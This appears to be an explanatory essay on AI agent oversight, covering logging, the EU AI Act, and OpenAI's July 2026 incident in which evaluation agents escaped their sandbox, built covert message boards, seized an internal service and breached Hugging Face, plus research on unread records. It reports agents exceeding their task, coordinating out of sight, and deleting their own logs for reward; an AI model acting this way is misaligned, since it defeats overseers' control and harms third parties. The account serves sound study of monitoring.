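# When records exist but nobody reads them: oversight of AI agents and the question of who watches

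## What separates having a record from scrutinising it?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching files, querying databases, running code and sending messages. The software that runs an agent usually records those actions automatically, and laws and companies increasingly require it to. Oversight of agents means checking what they did and correcting what they did wrong. It relies heavily on these records, because the appeal of an agent is that its user can stop watching. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when the user looks away, the work of checking moves to the permissions, records, checkpoints and repair procedures around the agent. A record is only one of these, and it is useful for checking only if a person or a program reads it.

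In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained data they should never have seen. The data might be, for instance, another customer's address and account balance.

A good log would record much of this story. Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog, specify one in detail in *Agentic process evidence*. It contains an identifier for the session, the name and version of the software running the agent, and a timeline of timestamped events. The events include the prompt, the model's reasoning, the tool calls with their arguments and results, and the agent's reply. An investigator could therefore find when the agent looked up the wrong customer, the data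 that came back, the address it wrote to and the full text it sent.

The log might still lack the information needed to decide whether the email was a breach. It may not show who authorised that recipient or which version of the company's data policy was in force. Nian and colleagues add a worse possibility, in which the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the content and a human approved the second attempt. If those events are missing, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around them. The log also doesn't label mistakes. A call that sends data to the wrong person has the same form as one that sends it to the right person, so somebody can find the error only by comparing the entry with what should have happened.

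A customer whose data leaked has the most reason to read the log, but probably does not know it exists. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a company can hold a complete technical record of an act while the affected person has not been told about it, has no identifier to quote and has no way to get a correction.

### Log, transcript, access, scrutiny

A log, in what follows, is an automatic, time-ordered record of what a system did. A transcript is the full record of one agent's run: its instructions, its actions, their results and, where the company keeps it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before or between its actions. (Outside reviewers worked from transcripts after OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.)

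A company can easily have logs without transcripts. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) noted that a log may cover everything an agent does, only summaries, or only actions above some level of significance, and that a deployer may choose not to store an agent's inputs, out of respect for users' privacy. The deployer is whoever uses an AI model in its own work or product, and may also be the developer that built the model.

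Access is the permission and the practical ability to open a record. Permission can be limited, and Chan and colleagues distinguish how much detail a reader may see (summary statistics, records with names removed, or records that identify people) from how many records the reader may open (all of them, those matching an approved search, or particular ones on request, with a reason). A reader with full permission may still be unable to open the records. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that most mid-sized companies have policies for retaining records, but often cannot prove that those policies cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

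Scrutinising a record means checking it against a standard, and it takes someone who can recognise a breach and report it. An engineer who reads the log of the misdirected email only to find out why the agent ran slowly is not scrutinising it, because he is not checking the email against any rule about customer data. A customer who receives forty pages of tool calls may care very much about that rule but be unable to tell which line broke it.

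### From record to correction

Five things have to happen between the wrong email and its correction. The software must record the act. Someone must then open the record, recognise the breach, and escalate it to a person with the authority to act on it. Finally, that person must act, perhaps by warning the customer and cutting back the agent's permissions.

Suppose agents commit 1,000 harmful acts, and some share of them remains after each step. The shares here are hypothetical and only illustrate how the steps combine.

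| Step | Share that passes | Acts remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software records the act | 95% | 950 |
| Someone opens the record | 10% | 95 |
| The reader recognises the breach | 70% | about 67 |
| The reader escalates it | 60% | about 40 |
| Someone with authority acts | 50% | about 20 |

The last figure is 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 19.95. If the company's software recorded every act, the number of corrected acts would rise from about 20 to 21. If the company instead kept its logging the same and doubled the share of records that someone opens, from 10% to 20%, the number would rise to about 40.

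The reason is simply that the shares multiply. Raising a step to 100% multiplies the total by one divided by its present share, and no improvement to that step alone can do better. For recording, that is 1/0.95, a gain of about 5%. For acting on findings it is a doubling. For opening records it is a factor of ten, so that reading the record of every harmful act would bring the total to just under 200. (Which still leaves 800 acts uncorrected, since the later steps lose most of what the readers open.)

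Each share in the table is a share of what survived the previous step, so the multiplication holds even if the steps affect one another. The comparisons are less reliable because they change one share and hold the others fixed, and the steps may not be independent. If a company doubles the number of records its staff open without hiring anyone, the staff will have to read faster. If their recognition rate then drops from 70% to 35%, the total is back at 20. Dependence can also improve recognition. In the email case, someone opens the log because of a complaint and so already knows what to look for.

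Complaints also matter because they direct readers to the records of harmful acts. The 10% is the share of *harmful* acts whose records someone opens, which could be much higher than the share of all records opened if victims notice the harm and complain. When no victim notices the harm, nothing directs a reader to the right record.

The same question arises in research on transparency and accountability, where Jonathan Fox asked in 2007 when disclosure in general leads anyone to answer for what is disclosed. That year, Bovens defined accountability as a relation in which an actor must answer to a forum that can question, judge and require a correction or some other consequence. Shi and DiFranzo apply that definition to AI agents and conclude that a log may be evidence in an accountability procedure but is not the procedure itself.

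### When the record itself is incomplete

The 95% in the table is generous, and some researchers would start the diagnosis with the records themselves. Nian and colleagues argue that for most deployed agents, nobody can confidently establish what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. The records often omit or poorly represent retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. An entry can also be useless. For example, a log might show that the agent called a database but omit both the query and the data that came back.

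Nian and colleagues state the consequence as a small theorem, which they say is not deep. Checking a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user" requires certain fields, including one for approval. If a required field is absent from every step that could bear on the rule, whether the agent complied is undecidable, however many events the log holds. One missing column in a log's design can therefore make a whole class of breaches impossible to detect from that log.

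Their measurements are weaker than their argument. Their main figure is 617 findings from a scan of six open-source agent projects. These findings are security flaws, mostly tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues infer that projects with such flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records either. That inference is plausible, but the figure does not count missing log entries.

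*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) comes closer to such a count. Engineers often protect logs with hash chains, in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. An unbroken chain shows that nobody altered the log, but not that the log is complete, because an entry the software never wrote leaves no gap. Entries go missing through ordinary faults, and Theodoro also cites research in which agents deleted their own log entries, sometimes unprompted, when doing so raised their reward.

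Theodoro built a test rig that replayed recorded agent sessions while a separate ledger counted every action. In the main condition, the rig killed and restarted the components that carry log entries to storage, which ran with their default settings. Across 277 runs, the agents' own log never held every action, and all the logs combined did so in two runs. In another study by Theodoro, an agent with a tool for running scripts sent 86% of its 1,283 actions through that tool, and the logs of its tool calls held one entry per script, however many actions the script contained.

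An auditor can sometimes use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many actions are missing from every log. Suppose one log holds 80 actions, a second holds 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log recorded 48 of the first log's 80, or 60%. If it recorded 60% of all actions, its 60 entries imply a total of 100. The two logs together hold 92 different actions, so an estimated 8 are missing from both.

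On Theodoro's rig, a version of this method gave a range that contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs over data integrity, and if those count as failures, the study no longer shows that the method meets its preregistered standard. The method also depends on having a record of the final state. Without one, the range contained the true number in only 10 runs. The most worrying problem for an auditor is that the method can fail with no outward sign. When simulated losses fell a fifth more heavily on actions that leave no mark on the final state, the range looked barely different but contained the true number only about 19% of the time.

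The crashes on this rig were deliberate, so the results don't show how often this happens to agents in real use. They do show that a log can be incomplete for mundane reasons even if nobody has tampered with it.

If the recording share were 50% rather than 95%, the baseline would fall from 20 corrected acts to about 10, and perfect logging would then double it. Even so, recording has more to gain than opening only if its share is the lower of the two, which with these numbers means below 10%. Incomplete logs also affect a later row of the table. A log without the approval field still counts as a record, and someone may well open it, but that reader cannot recognise the breach, so some of what looks like poor reading will be poor recording.

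Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and noted which controls were clearly visible in each. Records of the agent's actions were clearly visible in 37 documents, an independent check on the result in 4, a means of recovery in 2, and a way for anyone to contest the action in 1. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in detail, and public documents cannot show what companies do in private. Still, when builders describe their systems publicly, they describe the recording far more fully than what comes after it.

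Some improvements to recording also seem to require little time or effort. Nian and colleagues describe software that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. They report that this adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the model itself typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. The software does not capture the full chain of who delegated what to whom. But a company can install something like it once, whereas every new record takes more work to read.

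### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, treats recording and oversight as separate duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match. For other systems, the article does not specify whether a log must record, for example, who approved the recipient of an email.

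Article 14 requires the system's design to let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider (roughly, the developer) or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. A separate paragraph of the article requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

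A deployer that only stores its logs for six months has therefore met one duty out of several. Nobody is assigned to notice the misdirected email or report it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) interprets the Act in the same way: a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and even a well-structured one is only evidence towards the duties of oversight and monitoring. As better evidence, IAPP wants to see a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It does not count an organisational chart as an oversight control.

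None of the three articles specifies how many logs anyone must open, and requiring someone to read every log would probably not help. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers it naive of Article 14 to assume that human overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse what the agent does. The email is a fair test of whether actions can be reversed, since nobody can unsend it.

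As of December 2026, none of these three articles applies yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed the dates on which they apply. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

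Many agents will stay outside these articles even then. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a system's intended purpose as decisive, so a system intended for none of the uses in Annex III is not high-risk under that list. An agent that answers customers' emails for a shop probably falls outside it. Data protection law would still cover the leak, but the AI Act's duties to log and oversee might not apply to the agent that caused it.

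## What did OpenAI know before its agents breached Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. But some of its staff had known since late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission, and in early July responders shut down an internal service that agents had taken over. People inside the company therefore knew enough to have checked what else the agents were doing.

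Nearly everything public about what OpenAI knew comes from the company, mainly from the technical report it published on 26 August 2026. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They did not cover the May incidents or OpenAI's own investigation, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. This section therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's account of its own mistakes.

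### How the message board began

In ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the incident, an agent must find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internally hosted package store made by JFrog. The store could reach the internet, and agents in separate sandboxes could all write to it.

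The trouble started in training on 8 May, two months before the breach, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to get out through the package store and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using the store as a message board.

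OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but they kept appearing. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident.

### Where oversight broke

The table gives the main dates and, for each missed chance, the step between record and correction at which it was lost.

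| Date (2026) | What happened | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this date an internal team sees this, and sees an agent using the message board. | Apparently not escalated |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to an ExploitGym evaluation. On-call staff advise that it need not be stopped. | Not acted on |
| 5 July | After an outage and a second alert, responders find that agents control the package store, and take it offline. | Acted on, but not fully understood |
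| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume. | |
| 8–10 July | Agents regain internet access, build a new message board and find exposed Hugging Face credentials. | Transcripts not opened |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. | Transcripts not opened |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion, without knowing who was behind it. | |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. | Not understood |
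| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to stop the evaluations. | |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. | |

People at OpenAI noticed something on three occasions before 8 July. The days from 8 July are the only period when it is clear that nobody read the records.

### Late May: a sighting that went nowhere

The sighting around 26 May is the hardest to excuse because it was easy to interpret. The agents were using the internet without permission, and recognizing that this broke a rule did not require understanding how AI agents cooperate.

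WIRED reported in August that some employees clearly knew of the message board but apparently did not report it to the right safety and security leaders. WIRED based this mostly on OpenAI's report and a post on X by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. Stuckey wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms" when the company dealt with the July outage. WIRED asked OpenAI why the employees who knew had not told Stuckey and other executives. A spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

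The reason is still unknown. The team may have mistaken the messages for an odd research bug, told a manager who did nothing, or had no obvious person to tell. Each explanation would need a different remedy, and OpenAI has not published enough to show which is right.

If someone had escalated the late-May sighting promptly, OpenAI would have had about two weeks to close the board before it began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June. That date comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which the software developer Simon Willison based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in early August. According to Willison, the new model could read the messages earlier agents had left. It appears to be the model that later drove the attack.

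Closing it might not have been enough. OpenAI found other cases in training where agents improvised ways to communicate, and it thinks they developed the habit because they were trained to work in teams. But the model would at least have had fewer examples to learn from.

### 27 June: an alert that people investigated

A month later, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its internal research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation. On-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop it.

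The software recorded the activity, the tool raised an alert, and people opened it and found the source, but they misjudged how serious the activity was. The mistake is understandable because ExploitGym is designed to make agents hack things, so an agent scanning a network during a test can look like the test working as intended.

But the agents had gone well beyond the test. They had gained administrator access to the package store the evening before, and over the following week they used it to run their own commands there. The responders seem to have missed this, since OpenAI mentions evidence of an administrator-level takeover only in its account of 5 July. If they had checked the store's accounts more closely on 27 June, they might have found the takeover eight days earlier.

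OpenAI writes that the responders linked the scanning to an evaluation that was using the store as "an improvised message board and a network pivot" (a route from one part of the network to another). The most natural reading is that the responders knew about the message board that day, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also takes it this way. The responders may instead have identified only the evaluation, with OpenAI adding the description later, when it knew more.

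Where the failure occurred depends on whether the responders knew. If they did, the information had reached incident-response staff by 27 June but had still not reached their leaders by 5 July. A better channel from researchers to security staff would then not have been enough, because information was also getting lost within the security side.

### 5 July: the right repair for the wrong problem

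Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package store, which stopped working. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a takeover. They took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog.

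The response was substantive and, once it began, fairly quick. WIRED asks why the alert came a day after the outage, but OpenAI gives no time for the alert, so the gap may have been only a few hours. Axios reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

OpenAI had fixed a software flaw without changing the agents' tendency to look for such flaws and tell each other about them. Rebuilding the store happened to wipe the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication. If they had, they would have had a reason to keep the evaluations off until someone had read what the agents were writing.

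The evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI notes that the agents that built it had been trained while the old board was available.

In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy calls it negligence that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the package store but did not add monitoring to catch the next attempt. OpenAI's own account supports the factual part of this claim. The measures it lists for 5 and 6 July all restrict access to the store, and none adds monitoring.

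OpenAI defends itself by appealing to hindsight, but its wording varies. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have".

OpenAI can reasonably argue that the evidence on 27 June was ambiguous and became clear only in hindsight. That defence is much weaker for 5 July, when responders had found that agents controlled one of the company's own services. The agents' ability was not a complete surprise either. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that the research group Epoch AI already expected, based on expert assessments and hacking benchmarks, that leading models could carry out such an attack.

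### 8 to 20 July: nobody reading

Between 8 and 13 July, the agents wrote frankly in their transcripts about what they were doing. One agent looked at the message board, reasoned that this was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to join in. Others recognised that attacking a real company was outside their task but carried on. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

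No monitor was reading these transcripts. Axios reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) that, of the roughly 1,200 agents involved, investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI and none that did.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask about it as a possible victim. OpenAI missed a chance to identify its own agents only in a weak sense, because Hugging Face had not identified the attacker. Still, OpenAI had recently found its agents taking over one internal service, and some of its staff knew that agents had been reaching the internet. Someone who knew both facts might have thought to check whether OpenAI's agents were responsible.

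OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the package store. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face partly by luck. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to its own break-in.

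In its first public statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert. But the statement did not mention the late-May sighting or the 27 June alert, which OpenAI described in its technical report five weeks later. By then, according to WIRED, attorneys general from 15 US states had asked the company to preserve evidence, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena.

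### Why no monitor covered these runs

OpenAI puts several protections around the models its customers use. Classifiers block requests for dangerous hacking, standing instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model can review risky actions before they run. OpenAI left these protections off during the evaluations because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and the classifiers would have blocked the hacking it was trying to test.

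That explains why nothing blocked the agents, but not why nothing read their transcripts. A monitor that only reads transcripts and raises alerts would not change an agent's score unless someone stopped the run.

OpenAI did have monitors that read the models' chains of thought. It says in the technical report that it had focused them on internal coding agents rather than research workloads. According to its summary, they also covered many of its training runs for frontier models, but not the evaluations in this incident.

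It gives no reason why the agents with the fewest restrictions ran with no monitor on their reasoning, so the explanations here are guesses. Staff may have trusted the sandbox and seen little point in watching agents that supposedly could not get out. Or they may have expected a monitor to be useless on a hacking test, where almost every transcript looks suspicious.

OpenAI does not say whether its monitors covered the training runs in May in which the message board first appeared. If they did, either the monitors missed it or somebody received an alert and did not follow it up. In both cases, extending the same monitors to more runs would help less than it sounds.

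OpenAI instead had tools for monitoring computers and networks, which produced the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. Such tools can detect a scan or an odd use of credentials, but they give little indication of why it happened. The purpose was often explicit in the agents' reasoning, and it was what the responders most needed to know on 27 June.

### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July at the latest. The claim is quite plausible, because the agents had been on the internet since 8 July and wrote openly about what they were doing.

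The test is also weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident. While reviewing old transcripts, OpenAI used what its investigators had already found to improve the monitor's detection rate for the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If its current monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on a case it had been adjusted to catch. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen.

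OpenAI also has not published the monitor's false-positive rate, which affects whether the security team would have picked out the right alert in time. Wijk and colleagues say the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. As a hypothetical example, if there were 20,000 harmless transcripts and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, the team would have received 200 false alerts along with the real ones.

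The claim also covers only the alert, not how people would have responded to it. On 27 June, people received an alert, investigated it and let the evaluation continue. An earlier alert in July would have given them more time and, with the agents' reasoning attached, better evidence, but they would still have had to decide to stop the evaluation.

OpenAI also tested its customer protections on the incident. In preliminary experiments, the Codex reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Using the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's consumer products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Hindsight is less of a problem for these results because OpenAI was already using these protections with customers. But OpenAI does not say how it chose the transcripts or how many harmless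 actions the reviewer would have flagged.

These agents were also unusually easy to read, so a monitor that does well on the July transcripts could do worse on a model that reveals less of its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI researchers and outside experts had warned that Astra, the company's next model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

### The new rules

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, is trained by reinforcement learning or uses tools in an evaluation. For models of Astra's class, the requirement covers every use in which the model has access to tools. This closes the gap that left the July transcripts unread.

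OpenAI aims for the monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of flagging something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

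The pause rule is probably the most important change, because a severe alert should now stop the activity unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. In June, somebody had to decide to stop the evaluation.

With half an hour to notify and half an hour to decide, a response can take an hour, so it helps only if the alert comes early. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak. An alert triggered by the breach would have come too late to prevent that, but one triggered by the new message board on 8 July would have left more than two days to respond.

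In late May, people saw the problem without a monitor, so that failure needed a different remedy. OpenAI is writing a protocol that covers what employees notice as well as what monitors flag. It will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Much of this was still in development when OpenAI described it in August.

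The rules might not have changed the decision of 27 June. OpenAI describes the 30-minute pause as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, but that day's alert came from a network security tool. The wording of the rules also leaves room for interpretation. The scanning was real, but a responder who considered it a normal part of a hacking test might have called the alert a false positive and let the evaluation run.

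## Why do available records go unread?

OpenAI's staff could have opened the agents' transcripts at any point between 8 and 13 July, and some of them described the attack in plain English. Records that are open to everyone often get little more attention than these did. There are at least four reasons. Whoever reads a record does all the work but gets only a small part of the benefit. Readers tend to miss things that appear rarely. A company that discovers a breach may be worse off for knowing. And people who hand work to agents have little time to check it, and often little reason to.

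The right remedy depends on why the records go unread. Paying someone to read them, for example, does not help if that person fails to notice a breach in them.

### Reading costs one person and benefits many

Suppose a company publishes the logs of an agent that manages 10,000 customers' accounts. Checking the logs properly would cost $500 in somebody's time, and the errors found and corrected would be worth $2 to each customer. The check would be worth $20,000 in total, forty times its cost, but a customer who did it alone would spend $500 to gain $2. Each customer is better off leaving the check to someone else, and since all 10,000 face the same choice, nobody does it.

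Economists call this a free-rider problem. The customers could solve it by paying five cents each to hire a reader, which would leave each $1.95 better off. But a customer who keeps the five cents still benefits if the others pay, so collecting the money runs into the same problem.

The argument implies that few people will read the logs, mostly those with unusually large stakes, and that making the logs easier to open will change little. A customer with more than $500 at stake would check them without anyone else's help, and the other 9,999 customers would benefit for free. If finding and downloading the logs accounts for $10 of the $500 cost of checking them, free and instant access still leaves a customer paying $490 to gain $2.

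Company accounts offer a rough test. Public companies in the United States must file an annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes it immediately on a free website called EDGAR. Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, counted requests for these reports in the site's server log for 2003 to 2012. The average publicly traded company's report drew 28.4 requests over the filing day and the day after, and the median company's drew only nine on the filing day, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *who reads financial reports nobody* (2018).

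These counts are rough. Li and Sun, in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, note that the EDGAR log misses people who get the same information from Bloomberg, Yahoo Finance or the company's own website. Researchers also try to remove automated downloads. The University of Notre Dame publishes EDGAR counts that treat 50 or more downloads from a single internet address as automated, which could exclude an investment firm whose staff read a lot of filings. On the other hand, many people who download a report probably never read it.

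Loughran and McDonald also found that companies with publicly traded shares drew only slightly more requests than companies without them. This finding is harder to explain away, because the gap should be large if shareholders did much of the reading.

Readership can be measured more accurately for software licences, because shoppers have few other places to read them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small portion. Opening it took almost no effort, so Bakos and colleagues conclude that the work of reading and understanding it deters shoppers. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, had already found that displaying the licence more prominently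 did little to increase readership.

Low readership matters because a few careful readers are unlikely to protect everyone else. Defenders of standard contracts argue that if some buyers read the terms and walk away from bad ones, sellers have a reason to write better terms for everybody. But with one or two readers per 1,000 shoppers, a seller that drove away every reader would lose at most 0.2% of its shoppers. Marotta-Wurgler also found that people who read a licence were just as likely to buy the product whatever the terms.

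None of this isolates free riding from other causes. A shopper may skip the licence because it isn't negotiable, and a small investor may reasonably assume that the share price already reflects the annual report. The figures do show that putting a document in front of people, at no charge, gets very few of them to read it. (Governments have run into the same difficulty with their open-data portals.)

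Most agents' logs are private, so members of the public cannot leave the reading to one another, but employees inside a company can have the same incentive to do so. An engineer who spends an afternoon reading another team's transcripts loses that time for their own work, and the benefit goes to the other team or to people outside the company. Unlike 10,000 scattered customers, a company can assign someone to read the logs, but it has a good reason to do so only to the extent that the breaches harm the company itself.

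### People miss what is rare

Someone paid to read records will spend most of the day on harmless ones, and this seems to make people worse at noticing the harmful ones.

The best-known evidence comes from visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for a target in cluttered images somewhat like airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that each correct "no" encouraged people to end the next search a little sooner, until they were stopping too soon to find anything.

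Two years later Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that the volunteers had mostly seen the targets and pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 people to search 1,400 images each for a tool, such as a hammer. Half of the group could press a key to reverse their previous answer. People without this option missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. For people who could correct themselves, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

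If Fleck and Mitroff are right, rarity is mainly a problem for people who work very fast. Their volunteers took less than three seconds per image on average. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the finding applied much to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, then tested radiologists. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 breast-imaging specialists at an urban hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases the specialists saw showed cancer. Six of the specialists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half of the cases showed cancer. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in their daily work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily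 work were found by all six laboratory readers.

The two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, which might have made them more careful, although Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The laboratory readers also raised more false alarms (27% compared with 20% in the clinic), so part of their advantage may have come from a greater readiness to flag a case, though the difference in false alarms could be due to chance. Still, these were experts who could take their time, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to hasty key presses.

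Mitroff himself later reported a much larger effect, using data from a game called Airport Scanner. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They seemed to adjust to how often each particular item came up. People who read agents' records may have the same problem, because even if 1% of transcripts contain a breach, any specific kind of breach could be far rarer.

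Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and interrupted them after a quarter of the searches to ask whether they had been thinking about the task. Once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the targets added little to most of the predictions. Dewis and colleagues don't conclude that boredom explains everything, partly because that would be hard to reconcile with two decades of earlier work. Their measure depends on people noticing and admitting that their attention had drifted.

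The effect has been hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts that failed to reduce it, including filming the searchers, making them wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Studies in which two people search each image have produced mixed results.

Planting extra targets worked better. When Becker and colleagues mixed 50 images with known targets into 250 ordinary ones and told people afterwards where each planted target had been, people caught more of the real targets. In a further experiment, the feedback seemed to matter less than the impression that targets were common. Airports already do something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

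A company could plant known breaches among the transcripts its staff read. But the benefit in these experiments depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. Reviewers who get used to finding planted data leaks might be no better at noticing agents that leave each other messages in a package store, as OpenAI's agents did.

These experiments all used images, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for transcripts. Someone reading a transcript works through text for minutes at a time and has to apply a rule, which is different from spotting a hammer. Still, both main explanations, giving up early and losing concentration, seem likely to apply to someone reading their four-hundredth harmless transcript of the week. They apply much less to someone who opens a log because of a complaint and so expects to find something.

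### Knowing about a breach can be costly

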